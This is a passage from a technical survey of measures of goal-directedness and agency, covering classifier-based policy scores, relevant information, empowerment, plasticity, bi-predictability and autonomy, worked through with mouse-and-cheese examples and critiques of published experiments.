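G(π) = P(π given URS) / P(π given UPS)

The score runs from 0 to infinity, and 1 means the policy is equally likely under both sampling methods. An observer can also compare USS with UPS, or USS with URS. When comparing USS with URS, the observer assumes the policy pursues some reward and estimates how sparse that reward is.

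For example, a mouse lives in two rooms, and at each step it either stays where it is or crosses to the other room. It has four possible policies, so each has a probability of 25% under UPS. Under URS, each of the four moves (staying on the left, staying on the right, and crossing in either direction) gets its own random reward. With a discount of 0.9, so that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 as much, the scores relative to UPS are:

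| Mouse | Every move has a random reward | Only one move has a random reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goes to the left room and stays | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Goes to the right room and stays | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| Always crosses | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Never moves | 0.12 | 0.50 |

In the first column, the mouse that never moves scores far below the others. Staying in one room usually earns more reward than staying in the other, and crossing once to reach the better room loses little reward, so staying is rarely the best choice in both rooms. The mouse that always crosses scores above 1 because the rewards for crossing may be higher than the rewards for staying. If the observer attaches rewards only to rooms, the mice that settle in one room score 2 and the other two score 0. As with MEG, the score depends on whether the goals may refer to the mouse's own actions.

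### From a ratio to a classifier

Counting how often each policy appears works when there are only four policies, but an MDP with ten states and four actions has 4^10, or about a million. Xu and Rivera also point out that a tiny change to the rewards can change which policy is optimal, so an observer who wants to estimate the probability of one policy might sample for a very long time without seeing it.

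They turn the question round. Flip a coin, draw a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and ask how likely it is that a given policy came from URS. Call this probability p. By Bayes' rule,

p = ½ P(π given URS) / [ ½ P(π given URS) + ½ P(π given UPS) ]

The halves cancel. The probability that the policy came from UPS is 1 − p, which has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other gives

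p / (1 − p) = P(π given URS) / P(π given UPS) = G(π)

For the mouse that settles on the left, p is 0.340 / (0.340 + 0.250) = 0.576, and 0.576 / 0.424 = 1.36, as in the table. An observer can therefore generate many policies by both methods, label them, and train a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's output for a new policy estimates p. Orseau, McGill and Legg calculate a similar probability in small gridworlds by summing over a list of possible goals, which the classifier doesn't need.

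The classifier's inputs limit how good the result can be. If the classifier receives only a summary of the policy, such as the number of states where the system stays put, it can at best learn how much more common that summary is under URS than under UPS. It then gives the same score to every policy with that summary.

### Sparsity in place of simplicity

USS is a substitute for the uncomputable simplicity prior in Kosoy's measure. It treats sparse reward functions as simple because they take fewer bits to describe. With forty transitions, specifying a reward for only one takes 5.3 bits to identify the transition, plus the bits for the reward. At 8 bits per reward, that is 13.3 bits, against 320 bits for rewards on all forty. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024), which introduced USS, gives this justification.

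A simple reward function does not have to be sparse, though. A reward of 0 everywhere except +1 at the cheese is sparse, and a reward of −1 everywhere except 0 at the cheese is dense. Both take only a few words to state, and in a task that never ends the same behaviour is optimal for both, because they differ by a constant.

Very sparse rewards also produce ties. Xu, Ngo and Soto expect that most policies would often score 0 when only one transition is rewarded, because few policies are optimal for so narrow a goal. This seems to hold only if the reward is positive, since every policy that avoids the transition is optimal if the reward is negative. Half of the random rewards are negative, so if the observer chooses evenly among optimal policies, every policy scores at least ½. This is why the mouse that never moves scores 0.50 in the second column of the table. Dividing that column by the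 first gives the USS-to-URS ratio, which is by far the highest for this mouse, at 4.3. The case is extreme, but it shows that a policy can score high for sparsity by doing very little.

### Ten thousand small worlds

Xu and Rivera first tested the measure on 10,000 random deterministic MDPs, each with ten states, four actions and a discount of 0.9. Every state had at least one *self-loop*, an action that leaves the system in the same state. For each MDP, they assigned random rewards to a random number of transitions, from one to all of them. They computed optimal policies for half of the MDPs and used random policies for the other half. The classifier had to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without seeing the rewards.

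The classifier took different descriptions of the policy as input. One was the raw policy with the full transition table. Another was the number of steps from each state to a loop, and the length of that loop. The last was the number of states directly reachable from the states the policy visits, and whether the policy stays in a self-loop. Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by reachable states and then distance to a loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and a small neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features.

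Policies with more self-loops were less likely to have come from a reward function. A random policy stays put in at least a quarter of the states on average, because at least one action in four is a self-loop, whereas an optimal policy stays put only where no reachable state offers enough reward to justify leaving. Policies that reached states with more exits were more likely to have come from a reward function.

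Xu and Rivera link both features to theorems by Alexander Turner and others showing that optimal policies tend to keep their options open, and conclude that the measure is related to power-seeking. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that optimal policies in these worlds move around more than random ones. A classifier that counts self-loops would label a sentry who stays at whatever post he is given as a random policy.

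Xu, Ngo and Soto found that the classifier couldn't distinguish USS from URS in these worlds, and that the scores from the two procedures were almost equal. This isn't surprising, because if the number of rewarded transitions is equally likely to be anything from one to forty, about half of the transitions are rewarded on average. They thought that studying sparsity would need a more complicated environment or a better classifier.

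The results were also weaker in less regular worlds. Xu and Rivera gave every action a random probability of leading to each state, then found the optimal policy for each of 10,000 random reward functions. No policy came up more than three times, and they describe the distribution as roughly uniform. But with a million possible policies, 10,000 draws from an exactly uniform distribution would also produce a most common policy that appears two or three times. The test could therefore only have revealed a strong preference for particular policies.

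### A taxi that drives the wrong way

The next environment was Taxi, a standard game with 500 states and six actions, in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and drop them off. Finding exactly optimal policies for many reward functions would take too long, so Xu and Rivera trained the policies with Q-learning, which uses trial and error to build a table of estimates of each action's value in each state. They trained 50 tables on dense random rewards and 50 on sparse ones, where only 1% of the states had a sizeable reward. The classifiers were graph neural networks, which take into account the environment's layout.

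After enough training, the classifiers could tell the two groups apart with a test loss below 0.2. A classifier that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693, and a loss of 0.2 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 82%. Xu and Rivera then combined up to 40 classifiers for further tests, keeping any with a loss below 0.6, which is a low bar because it corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 55%.

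They wanted to know whether the classifiers would also give sensible scores to policies from other sources. On the URS-to-UPS comparison, policies trained on Taxi's normal reward scored high, as they should. Other results were harder to explain:

| Test policies | What Xu and Rivera expected | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on Taxi's own, fairly sparse reward | Perhaps sparse | Rated as dense, however long the training |
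| Chosen by a search algorithm that looks ahead | More goal-directed than the trained policies | About the same, with less confidence |
| Trained policies with half of their "stay" actions changed to moves | Less goal-directed, since a good policy should stay in high-reward states | More goal-directed than the originals |
| Trained policies with 70 to 80 actions changed so that the taxi gets stuck in loops | Less goal-directed | About the same |

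The last row uses a test of coherence that Xu and Rivera take from John Wentworth. An agent with a distant goal should act as if each state had a value, and always move to the available state with the highest value. The mouse that always crosses fails this test, because leaving the left room when it could stay implies that the right room is worth more, and leaving the right room implies the opposite. The mouse still scored 1.17 on URS, because crossing itself can earn a reward. Wentworth's test excludes such immediate rewards.

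Xu and Rivera also swapped every action with its neighbour in the list. In Taxi, this exchanges south with north, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. The taxi then drove in the opposite direction everywhere, but the score didn't change. They conclude that the classifiers were probably measuring how often the policy stays in the same state, and call this negative evidence about whether the classifiers generalise properly.

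The ratings also depended on the settings. When they rewarded 10% of the states instead of 1%, all the test policies moved much closer to the sparse side. They describe these tests as inconclusive and suggest not putting much weight on them in either direction. That seems fair for most of them, but the reversed taxi is stronger evidence, because a measure that can't tell a taxi driving to its passenger from one driving away isn't measuring how well the policy pursues anything.

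### One token, ten tokens or all of them

The last experiment used LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta. Since there was no list of states to reward, Xu and Rivera varied the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token of a text. They fine-tuned copies of the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and calculated the loss on one random token, ten random tokens or every token in each text. They treated the first two as sparse rewards and the last as a dense one.

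A classifier learned to distinguish one-token training from all-token training using the models' activations. When tested on copies of the models fine-tuned on another set of maths problems, Orca-Math, it rated the one-token models as the most sparse, the all-token models as the least, and the ten-token models in between, although it was not trained on any ten-token models. A second classifier, trained on ten-token and all-token models, also rated one-token models as the most sparse. Changing the random seed made almost no difference.

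Xu and Rivera report an accuracy above 70% for the dense loss, where guessing would give 50%. The one-token classifier also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) as sparse with about 66% accuracy, a result they call tentative. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. Xu and Rivera count it as sparse because it updates the model once per text, but its loss adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in both answers, so it isn't clear that "sparse" is the right label.

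The classifier detects something that carries over from one dataset to another, but the design of the sparse loss suggests that it has nothing to do with goals. If training draws a new random token each time, the expected loss on that token equals the mean loss over the whole text. The one-token and all-token models therefore have the same objective, and the one-token models get a noisier estimate of it. In an MDP, by contrast, moving from dense to sparse rewards changes which policy is best. A classifier that sorted models by how noisy their training was would also put the ten-token models in the middle.

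Two details of the loss are unclear. Most of the paper describes a loss on random tokens, but one passage describes a loss on the last tokens of each text, which in a maths problem would usually include the answer. A loss on the answer alone would be closer to rewarding an outcome. The printed code also samples the positions of the model's predictions and of the correct tokens separately. If the two samples differed, the sparse models learned to match the wrong tokens, which would make them easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to goals.

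Other research shows that fine-tuning easily leaves marks that a classifier could use. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes. It compared their activations on the first five tokens of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the average difference to a model's activations made it write text like its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect.

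These are traces of what a model was trained on, and in Xu and Rivera's experiment the sparse and dense models saw the same problems. But the traces may differ in strength, since a model that learns from every token probably changes more in each step than one that learns from a single token. Xu and Rivera found that detection improved as training went on, which fits this explanation as well as theirs. A better test would compare sparse and dense models that fine-tuning had changed by the same amount.

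### Whether sparse training means having a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more general objection to inferring goals from sparse training. They accept that a classifier removes the need to define a goal precisely, because the observer supplies examples of goal-directed systems and hopes that the classifier learns what they have in common. But different systems may pursue the same goal through completely different internal processes, and even a single system may use several such processes. A pattern that marks sparse training in one model may therefore be absent from another model that has a goal.

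They also argue that a goal isn't always fully inside the system. A mouse that has learned to find cheese may only be aware of looking for something yellow. If so, its activations would not show that it is after cheese, and its goal would depend partly on the yellow things around it being cheese.

To test whether goals are readable, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. Both linear and non-linear classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault, but think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly. Xu and Rivera instead read the activations of copies of a single model. Separately trained networks can arrange the same computation in many ways, so their raw weights may be hard to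 compare even if each network has a clear goal. Rajcic and Søgaard's philosophical points are therefore stronger objections than their experiment. Even if a classifier could identify sparse training perfectly, it would still have to be shown that sparse training gives models goals.

Xu and Rivera acknowledge that it is difficult to establish whether the classifiers measure goal-directedness, because outside toy examples nobody knows which policies are goal-directed. They don't want to assume that a certain kind of training produces goal-directed policies, since they hope to test that hypothesis. They also warn that they tested only one type of language model, that the classifiers may have learned peculiarities of the fine-tuning process, and that each experiment approximates the definition more loosely than the one before.

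Xu and Rivera speculate that ordinary pre-training may teach a language model to understand instructions without giving it goals of its own, because correcting the model on every token is a very dense signal. If they are right, developers could choose dense training signals where they want to avoid goal-directedness. Testing this would require models trained with rewards for different behaviors, not only with losses that cover different numbers of tokens.

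No one appears to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026, or applied the classifier to a newer language model. The nearest later work is by Arghal and colleagues, who cite Xu and Rivera but don't use sparsity. They train classifiers on a language model's activations to recover what it represents about its grid and the moves it plans to make, then check whether its actions make sense given those representations. This method doesn't require assuming which kind of training produces goals.

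## Information used and control available: relevant information and empowerment

A mouse that goes to the cheese every time has to find out where it is each time, while a mouse that always goes left doesn't have to find out anything. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, define *relevant information* as the least a system has to know about its situation to do a given job well enough. If S is the state, A is the action and u is the expected utility to reach, it is

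R(u) = min I(S; A), over all policies with an expected utility of at least u

where I(S; A) is the mutual information between state and action. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, a mouse needs 1 bit to get it every time and 0.278 bits (0.193 nats) to get it 80% of the time. It needs none to get it half the time, because always going left is enough. Mutual information is symmetric, so R(u) is also the least information about the world that the actions must contain, as *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* (2014) points out. Someone who saw only the moves of a mouse with an 80% success rate would learn at least 0.278 bits per trial about where the cheese was.

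Polani and colleagues arrived at this formula by fixing two faults in an earlier one, which assumed that the system picks evenly among its best actions and didn't account for how much worse the other actions are. Suppose a quiz show contestant chooses between two doors, one hiding a prize of 100,000 and the other nothing. Finding the better door takes 1 bit. If the other door instead hides 99,999, the earlier formula still gives 1 bit, although a contestant who picks blindly averages 99,999.5. R(u) is 0 for a contestant who accepts that average.

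The other fault involves ties. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. In one, only the first action is good, and in the other, both actions are equally good. A system that picks evenly among its best actions uses 0.311 bits of information about the situation, but always taking the first action does just as well and uses none.

### Compressing the world into an action

The formula comes from *rate-distortion theory*, the part of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. A sender who tolerates some errors can use fewer bits, and the rate-distortion function gives the fewest bits that keep the average error within a limit. If the message is the state, the copy is the action and the error is lost utility, this function becomes relevant information. For example, sending the results of fair coin flips with 20% errors takes 0.278 bits per flip, the same as the 80% mouse needs.

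In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani extend the analogy to sequences of decisions. They add up the information a system will need for all its future choices, as reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, and look for the best trade-off between the two totals.

To compute relevant information for a single decision, Polani and colleagues minimise I(S; A) − βE[U], where a larger β gives more weight to utility. They use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which alternates between two updates:

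1. Set π(a given s) in proportion to p(a) × e^(βU(s, a)).
2. Set p(a) to the average of π(a given s) over all states.

Here p(a) is how often the system takes action a overall. The first update is the soft-optimal formula from MEG with p(a) as an extra factor, so a system that often goes left overall is more likely to go left in every state.

### Cheese that is usually on the left

To see how relevant information differs from MEG, suppose that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time. All the scores are in bits:

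| Mouse | Gets the cheese | MEG toward cheese | Information its moves carry about the cheese's side | Least information for that success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Always towards the cheese | 100% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Towards it 80% of the time | 80% | 0.278 | 0.105 | 0 |

The mouse that always goes left gets a MEG score of 0.531 because a random mouse would get the cheese only half the time. But its moves carry no information about where the cheese is, since it goes left either way. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) measures the information used in an action as the logarithm of the ratio between the action's probability in the current situation and its average probability over all situations. For this mouse the two probabilities are equal, so the result is zero. This measure compares an action with the system's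 own average behaviour, whereas MEG compares behaviour with uniformly random action.

Of the perfect mouse's 1 bit of MEG, 0.469 bits come from responding to the cheese and 0.531 bits come from going left nine times in ten. For a single decision, relevant information can't exceed MEG at the same expected utility, because the policy's average action distribution is at least as close to the policy as the uniform distribution is.

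The algorithm shows the effect of changing the baseline. With utilities of ±1, β = ln 2 and a uniform initial p(a), the first pass gives MEG's soft-optimal policy, in which the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time and left 74% of the time overall. The second pass uses this 74% as the baseline probability of going left, and the mouse then goes left 87% of the time. The third pass gives 93%, and the passes converge on always going left. At this β, the penalty for using information about the cheese's location exceeds the gain in utility. The optimal policy uses that information only when β is above ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

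MEG fits the intuition that a goal-directed system does better than we would expect by chance, and relevant information fits the intuition that such a system has to respond to its circumstances. Neither measure can show whether the first mouse goes left *because* the cheese is usually there. Finding that out would take an experiment like the one Kenton and colleagues describe.

An agent can also use information badly. The 80/20 mouse's moves carry 0.105 bits about the cheese, but it gets less cheese than the mouse that ignores that information. R(u) describes what the task requires, so an observer scoring a particular mouse also has to measure how much information its moves carry.

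Polani and colleagues applied the method to a simulated colony of cells that reproduces if it reaches 100 cells. At each step the colony commits some of its cells to growth, and these either double or die, while the rest shrink in number by a fixed fraction. When that fraction was a half, the optimal strategy used about 4.84 bits of information about the colony's size and succeeded with a probability of about 0.28, averaged over sizes. A less exact strategy used 1.73 bits and succeeded with a probability of about 0.27, so using nearly two thirds less information lowered the probability of success by about one percentage point. In a repeated task like this, the value of a choice depends on later choices, so they had to alternate between updating the values and updating the strategy. This converged in every example they tried, but they have not proved that it always does.

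### Empowerment

Tishby and Polani note that information theory has two basic optimisation problems. One takes the source as given and minimises the information in the copy, which leads to relevant information. The other takes a noisy channel as given and maximises the information that the input can send through it, and this maximum is the *channel capacity*. *Empowerment* is the capacity of the channel from a system's actions to what it later observes:

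E(s) = max I(A; S′ given s), over all probability distributions of A

S′ is the later observation, and A can be a single action or a sequence of actions. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they describe it as the options "available and visible to the organism".

If the result of each action is fixed, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A mouse on an open square whose four moves lead to four places has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a dead end, walls block three of the moves and leave the mouse where it is, so there are two possible results and empowerment is 1 bit. A mouse in a sealed box has 0 bits. Noise also lowers empowerment. On the icy squares in Kenton and colleagues' example, where the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, the choice between left and right gives it 0.189 bits.

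Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe a maze of 10 by 10 squares in which the agent can also stay put. Empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits at the worst square, from which the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits at the best, from which it can reach 46.

The formula takes the maximum over everything the mouse could do, so what it actually does doesn't affect the result. The perfect mouse, the 80/20 mouse, the mouse that always goes left and the mouse that tosses a coin all have 1 bit of control over where they end up. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* makes the same point about people, describing the maximising policy as a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the person will do.

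Pursuing a goal can therefore reduce empowerment. When a mouse leaves an open square to get cheese in a dead end, its empowerment drops from 2 bits to 1, though its MEG score toward cheese may be the highest possible. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a program that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal in a state with few options. They also hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment. Since this hypothesis treats empowerment as a goal, an observer could test it by using empowerment as the utility function in MEG.

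The two measures do agree at zero, since a system that can't affect the target variables in any state scores 0 on both.

Like MEG, empowerment depends on the variables the observer chooses. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can push. If the agent can't sense the box, every square has the same empowerment. If the agent can sense it, the squares near the box have higher empowerment, because different routes to the same square may leave the box in different places.

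Empowerment also depends on whether the calculation treats the state as known. Suppose a mouse senses only whether it got cheese. Its empowerment is 1 bit if the calculation takes the cheese's side as known, and 0 if it averages over both sides, because then either move gets cheese half the time.

A longer horizon can also make the measure useless. In 100 steps, the agent in the maze can reach every square from every other, so all the squares score the same.

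### Plasticity

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) sets out how the definition of empowerment has changed. In the original version, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In 2011, Philippe Capdepuy allowed the agent to react along the way by using *directed information*, which counts the influence of actions on later observations but not the influence of observations on later actions. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) extended this to any two stretches of time and defined the opposite quantity, *plasticity*, as the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions, maximised over a set of environments.

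An agent's plasticity provably equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so Alice's power to influence Bob (her empowerment) is the same quantity as Bob's capacity to be influenced by her (his plasticity).

Abel and colleagues also define both quantities for one agent in one environment, without a maximum, and these versions do depend on the policy. Suppose that a mouse sees which side the cheese is on, moves, and then sees where it is. With the cheese equally often on each side, the scores in bits are:

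| Mouse | Plasticity | Empowerment of this particular mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always towards the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Towards it 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 |

The perfect mouse has zero empowerment because the cheese's side determines its move, so the move adds no information. The two columns add up to at most 1 bit, the maximum entropy of a choice between two moves. Abel and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, so an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same stretches of time.

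Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if both quantities are above zero. If the single-agent version of empowerment is the relevant one, this rules out the perfect mouse and every other deterministic system, because a deterministic system's actions add no information to its history. Taking the maximum over many possible policies would avoid the problem, but the score would then no longer describe this particular mouse. They leave efficient methods of estimating either quantity to future work.

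### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, object that empowerment measures influence in one direction only. Their alternative, *bi-predictability*, is the share of all the uncertainty in an interaction that links what came before an outcome with the outcome itself:

P = I(S, A; S′) / [ H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) ]

P is the information that the state S and action A together share with the outcome S′, divided by H(S) + H(A) + H(S′). P can't exceed ½, because the shared information can't be larger than H(S′) or than H(S) + H(A), and the smaller of the two is at most half their sum. Hafez and colleagues measured about 0.48 for a simulated double pendulum, which has no actions, and 0.33 for trained controllers of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

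The score is therefore higher for a pendulum than for a system that somebody trained to run. The mice show why:

| Mouse | P if the outcome is where the mouse and the cheese are | P if the outcome is whether it got the cheese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| At random | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.463 | 0.265 |
| Always towards the cheese | 0.333 | 0 |

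The better a mouse follows the cheese, the lower its score. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026) explains that when actions respond to the state, the overlap between them takes up part of the total uncertainty without making the outcome more predictable. In the last column, the perfect mouse scores 0 because its outcome is always the same, leaving nothing to predict.

Hafez and colleagues treat a system as an agent if the state doesn't fully determine its action, its action affects the outcome, and predicting the outcome from the state and action differs in difficulty from predicting the state and action from the outcome. If the outcome is whether the mouse got cheese, the mouse that tosses a coin meets all three conditions. The mouse that never misses doesn't count as an agent, because the state fully determines its action.

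P may be more useful for detecting when something has gone wrong. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the running robot in eight ways, such as changing gravity or adding noise to its observations. P crossed its alarm threshold after a median of 74 time windows, compared with 184 for the reward. An alarm that combined P with three related quantities caught 89% of the disturbances, while reward caught 44%, although an alarm with four triggers has more chances to go off by mistake. The observer must first sort continuous measurements into bins, because the ceiling of ½ holds only for discrete variables. For the pendulum, two choices of bins and windows gave nearly the same result, 0.476 and 0.473.

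## Information-theoretic measures of autonomy

Unlike empowerment, measures of autonomy quantify how much a system and its environment each determine the system's next state. They require only a boundary between the system and its environment and the transition probabilities of both, not a utility function or a list of actions.

Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, offered two tentative formulas. In this section S is the system's state, E is the environment's state or recent history, and S′ is the system's state one step later:

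A = I(S′; S given E)

A* = I(S′; S)

A is the information that the system's state provides about its next state beyond what the environment already provides. A* is all the information that the system's state provides about its next state, without conditioning on the environment.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system can't influence its environment, and A* when it has full control. For example, suppose a mouse alternates between an hour asleep and an hour awake, in a cage whose lamp is on exactly when the mouse is awake. In one cage a timer runs the lamp, and the mouse wakes and sleeps with the light. In another the mouse keeps its own rhythm and works the lamp with a switch. In both cages the mouse's present state predicts its next one perfectly, so A* is 1 bit. The lamp predicts it just as well, so A is 0. The right answer is 0 for the cage with the timer and 1 bit for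 the cage with the switch.

The two cages produce the same record, so any formula that uses only the record gives the same value for both. Bertschinger and colleagues propose a causal version of the measure for cases where the observer knows how the parts interact. If an experimenter wakes or sedates the mouse at random in the cage with the switch, its whole rhythm shifts, and the causal measure is 1 bit. In the cage with the timer, the mouse is back in step with the lamp an hour later, and the causal measure is 0 bits.

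### An identity, and informational closure

A and A* come from two ways of dividing the same total, which is the information that the system and its environment together carry about the system's next state:

I(S′; S, E) = H(S′) − H(S′ given S, E)

Subtract H(S′ given S) and add it back:

I(S′; S, E) = [H(S′) − H(S′ given S)] + [H(S′ given S) − H(S′ given S, E)] = I(S′; S) + I(S′; E given S)

Doing the same with H(S′ given E) divides the total into I(S′; E) + I(S′; S given E). Since both sums equal the total,

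I(S′; S) + I(S′; E given S) = I(S′; E) + I(S′; S given E)

The second term on the left is the *information flow* into the system, which is how much information the environment adds to a prediction that already uses the system's own state. A system is *informationally closed* if this flow is 0.

The three systems below each hold one bit, which is equally likely to start at 0 or 1. The environment is a fair coin, tossed at every step. The exclusive-or system flips its bit when the coin shows heads and keeps it otherwise. The last row describes the mouse with the lamp, in either cage.

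| System | A* | A | Information flow in | I(S′; E) | A* − A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of itself and the environment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mouse in step with the lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first row assumes the observer considers both starting values possible. In a record of a single run, the value never changes, so every entry would be 0.

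For the exclusive-or system, neither its current value nor the coin alone gives any information about the next value, but together they determine it. Bertschinger and colleagues call such interactions synergetic and consider them an unsolved problem, because the result can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone. Knowing the causal structure doesn't help. The two scores also respond differently to a biased coin. If it shows heads only 10% of the time, A stays at 1 bit but A* rises from 0 to 0.53 bits, although the system follows the same rule.

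Closure can be trivial or non-trivial. The system that keeps its value is trivially closed because it is independent of its environment. The mouse is non-trivially closed because its state is correlated with the lamp's, but an observer who knows the mouse's state learns nothing more about its next state from the lamp. *Non-trivial informational closure* (NTIC) measures this second kind as I(S′; E) minus the information flow, which equals A* − A by the identity.

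*Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) uses a simple Bayesian learner to examine the idea that non-trivial informational closure (NTIC) captures what it means to model an environment, whatever the modeller's internal structure. The paper attributes this idea to earlier work by Bertschinger and others. A caged mouse whose sleep cycle matches a lamp on a timer fits the idea well, since the cycle works as a model of the lamp. Such knowledge contributes to NTIC whether or not it is useful to the system. An observer could find out whether it is useful only by scrambling it and watching what happens to the system.

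A high NTIC doesn't guarantee that a system is closed. For example, a mouse that stays synchronized with two timers of different periods and also copies a fresh coin toss has an NTIC of 2 bits, but it isn't closed because its information flow is 1 bit.

Closure does not mean independence either. In the first cage, the timer controls the mouse completely, yet the information flow is 0. Closure and independence coincide when S is a coarse description of a system and E is the fine detail, as with a clock's hands and the atoms in its gears. *Emergence* (2025), a review, explains that informational closure then means that an observer can predict the coarse description without the detail, and causal closure means that someone can control it without the detail. *Software in the natural world* (2024) proves that the two kinds of closure are equivalent for a wide range of processes, but adds that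 its theory is still difficult to apply to data from large systems.

### Looking for individuals

These measures require the observer to know where the system ends. One of Bertschinger and colleagues' test cases was the glider in Conway's Game of Life, a pattern that travels across a grid of cells, so the cells that make it up change as it moves. They concluded that the distinction between system and environment is less straightforward than it looks.

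Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use the measures to find the boundary between an individual and its environment. They want a procedure that visitors to another planet could follow to find living individuals without knowing in advance what they look like. The visitors would measure many variables over time, guess that some of them form a system, and then add others one at a time. If autonomy rises and the information flow falls, the added variable is probably part of the individual.

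Suppose there are three variables. X and Y are bits that trade values at every step, and Z is the colour of a pebble, black or white, which never changes:

| Candidate system | A* | Information flow in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0 | 1 |
| X and Y | 2 | 0 |
| X, Y and the pebble | 3 | 0 |

Adding Y improves both numbers because a flow that used to cross the boundary is now inside it. Adding the pebble raises A* without reducing the flow across the boundary, so only the second test excludes it. Krakauer and colleagues prove that A and A* can never fall as the system grows, so an observer who looked only for rising autonomy could keep adding pebbles indefinitely.

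They suggest that A suits organisms, and that A* − A will be high for colonies, where individuals and their environment enter into "complex synergistic relationships". But A* − A is −1 for the exclusive-or system, their own standard example of synergy. By their formula, a high value means that a system and its environment carry the same information about what comes next, which is closer to redundancy. They also assume accurate measurements at a sensible scale, and warn that the regularities may not appear over very short or very long intervals.

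More recent work identifies individuals by intervening. In the preprint *Individuality from information and intervention*, Doubrovinski (2026) notes that comparing the contents of two exact copies of an object can't show that there are two of them, but a change to one copy doesn't spread to the other. Doubrovinski follows such changes through cellular automata (grids of cells that all update by one local rule) and counts a later region as a descendant if, among other conditions, a short program can locate it and an observer can recover the change from it. Under a rule based on exclusive-or, a square pattern q cells wide provably splits into four separate individuals by step q.

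*Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) tested a different method on a simulator in which small programs copy themselves. The search had no labels identifying the programs, and it reconstructed which variables depend on which by replaying single steps with changes. The organisms and births it found matched the simulator's withheld record in every run. This is good evidence that an automatic search can find individuals when every variable is available, which is rare in biology.

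### Autonomy by regression

Estimating entropies takes a lot of data. *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) proposes a measure that needs only linear regression. It adapts Granger causality, an idea from economics that one time series influences another if the first one's past improves predictions of the second. *G-autonomy* measures whether a system's own past improves predictions of its behavior that already use the past of its environment. The score is the natural logarithm of the prediction error variance without the system's past divided by the variance with it.

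For example, suppose a mouse's hunger each hour is 0.8 times its previous level plus a random change with a variance of 1, and nothing in the environment affects its hunger. Predictions from the environment alone have an error variance of 1/(1 − 0.8²) = 2.78. Including past hunger reduces this to 1, so the G-autonomy is ln 2.78 = 1.02.

*Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth) connects this method with the measures above. A Gaussian variable with variance v has an entropy of ½ ln v plus a constant, so the difference between the two entropies is half the logarithm of the ratio of their variances. The hunger example therefore has an A of 0.51 nats, half its G-autonomy. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) later reformulated the measure for systems described by several variables.

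The equivalence fails when the variables are not Gaussian. A linear regression cannot detect the exclusive-or rule, because the next value is uncorrelated with each input taken separately. That system would therefore have a G-autonomy of 0 and an A of 1 bit. Seth illustrated G-autonomy on artificial time series and a simulation of predators and prey.

### Whether the system is one thing

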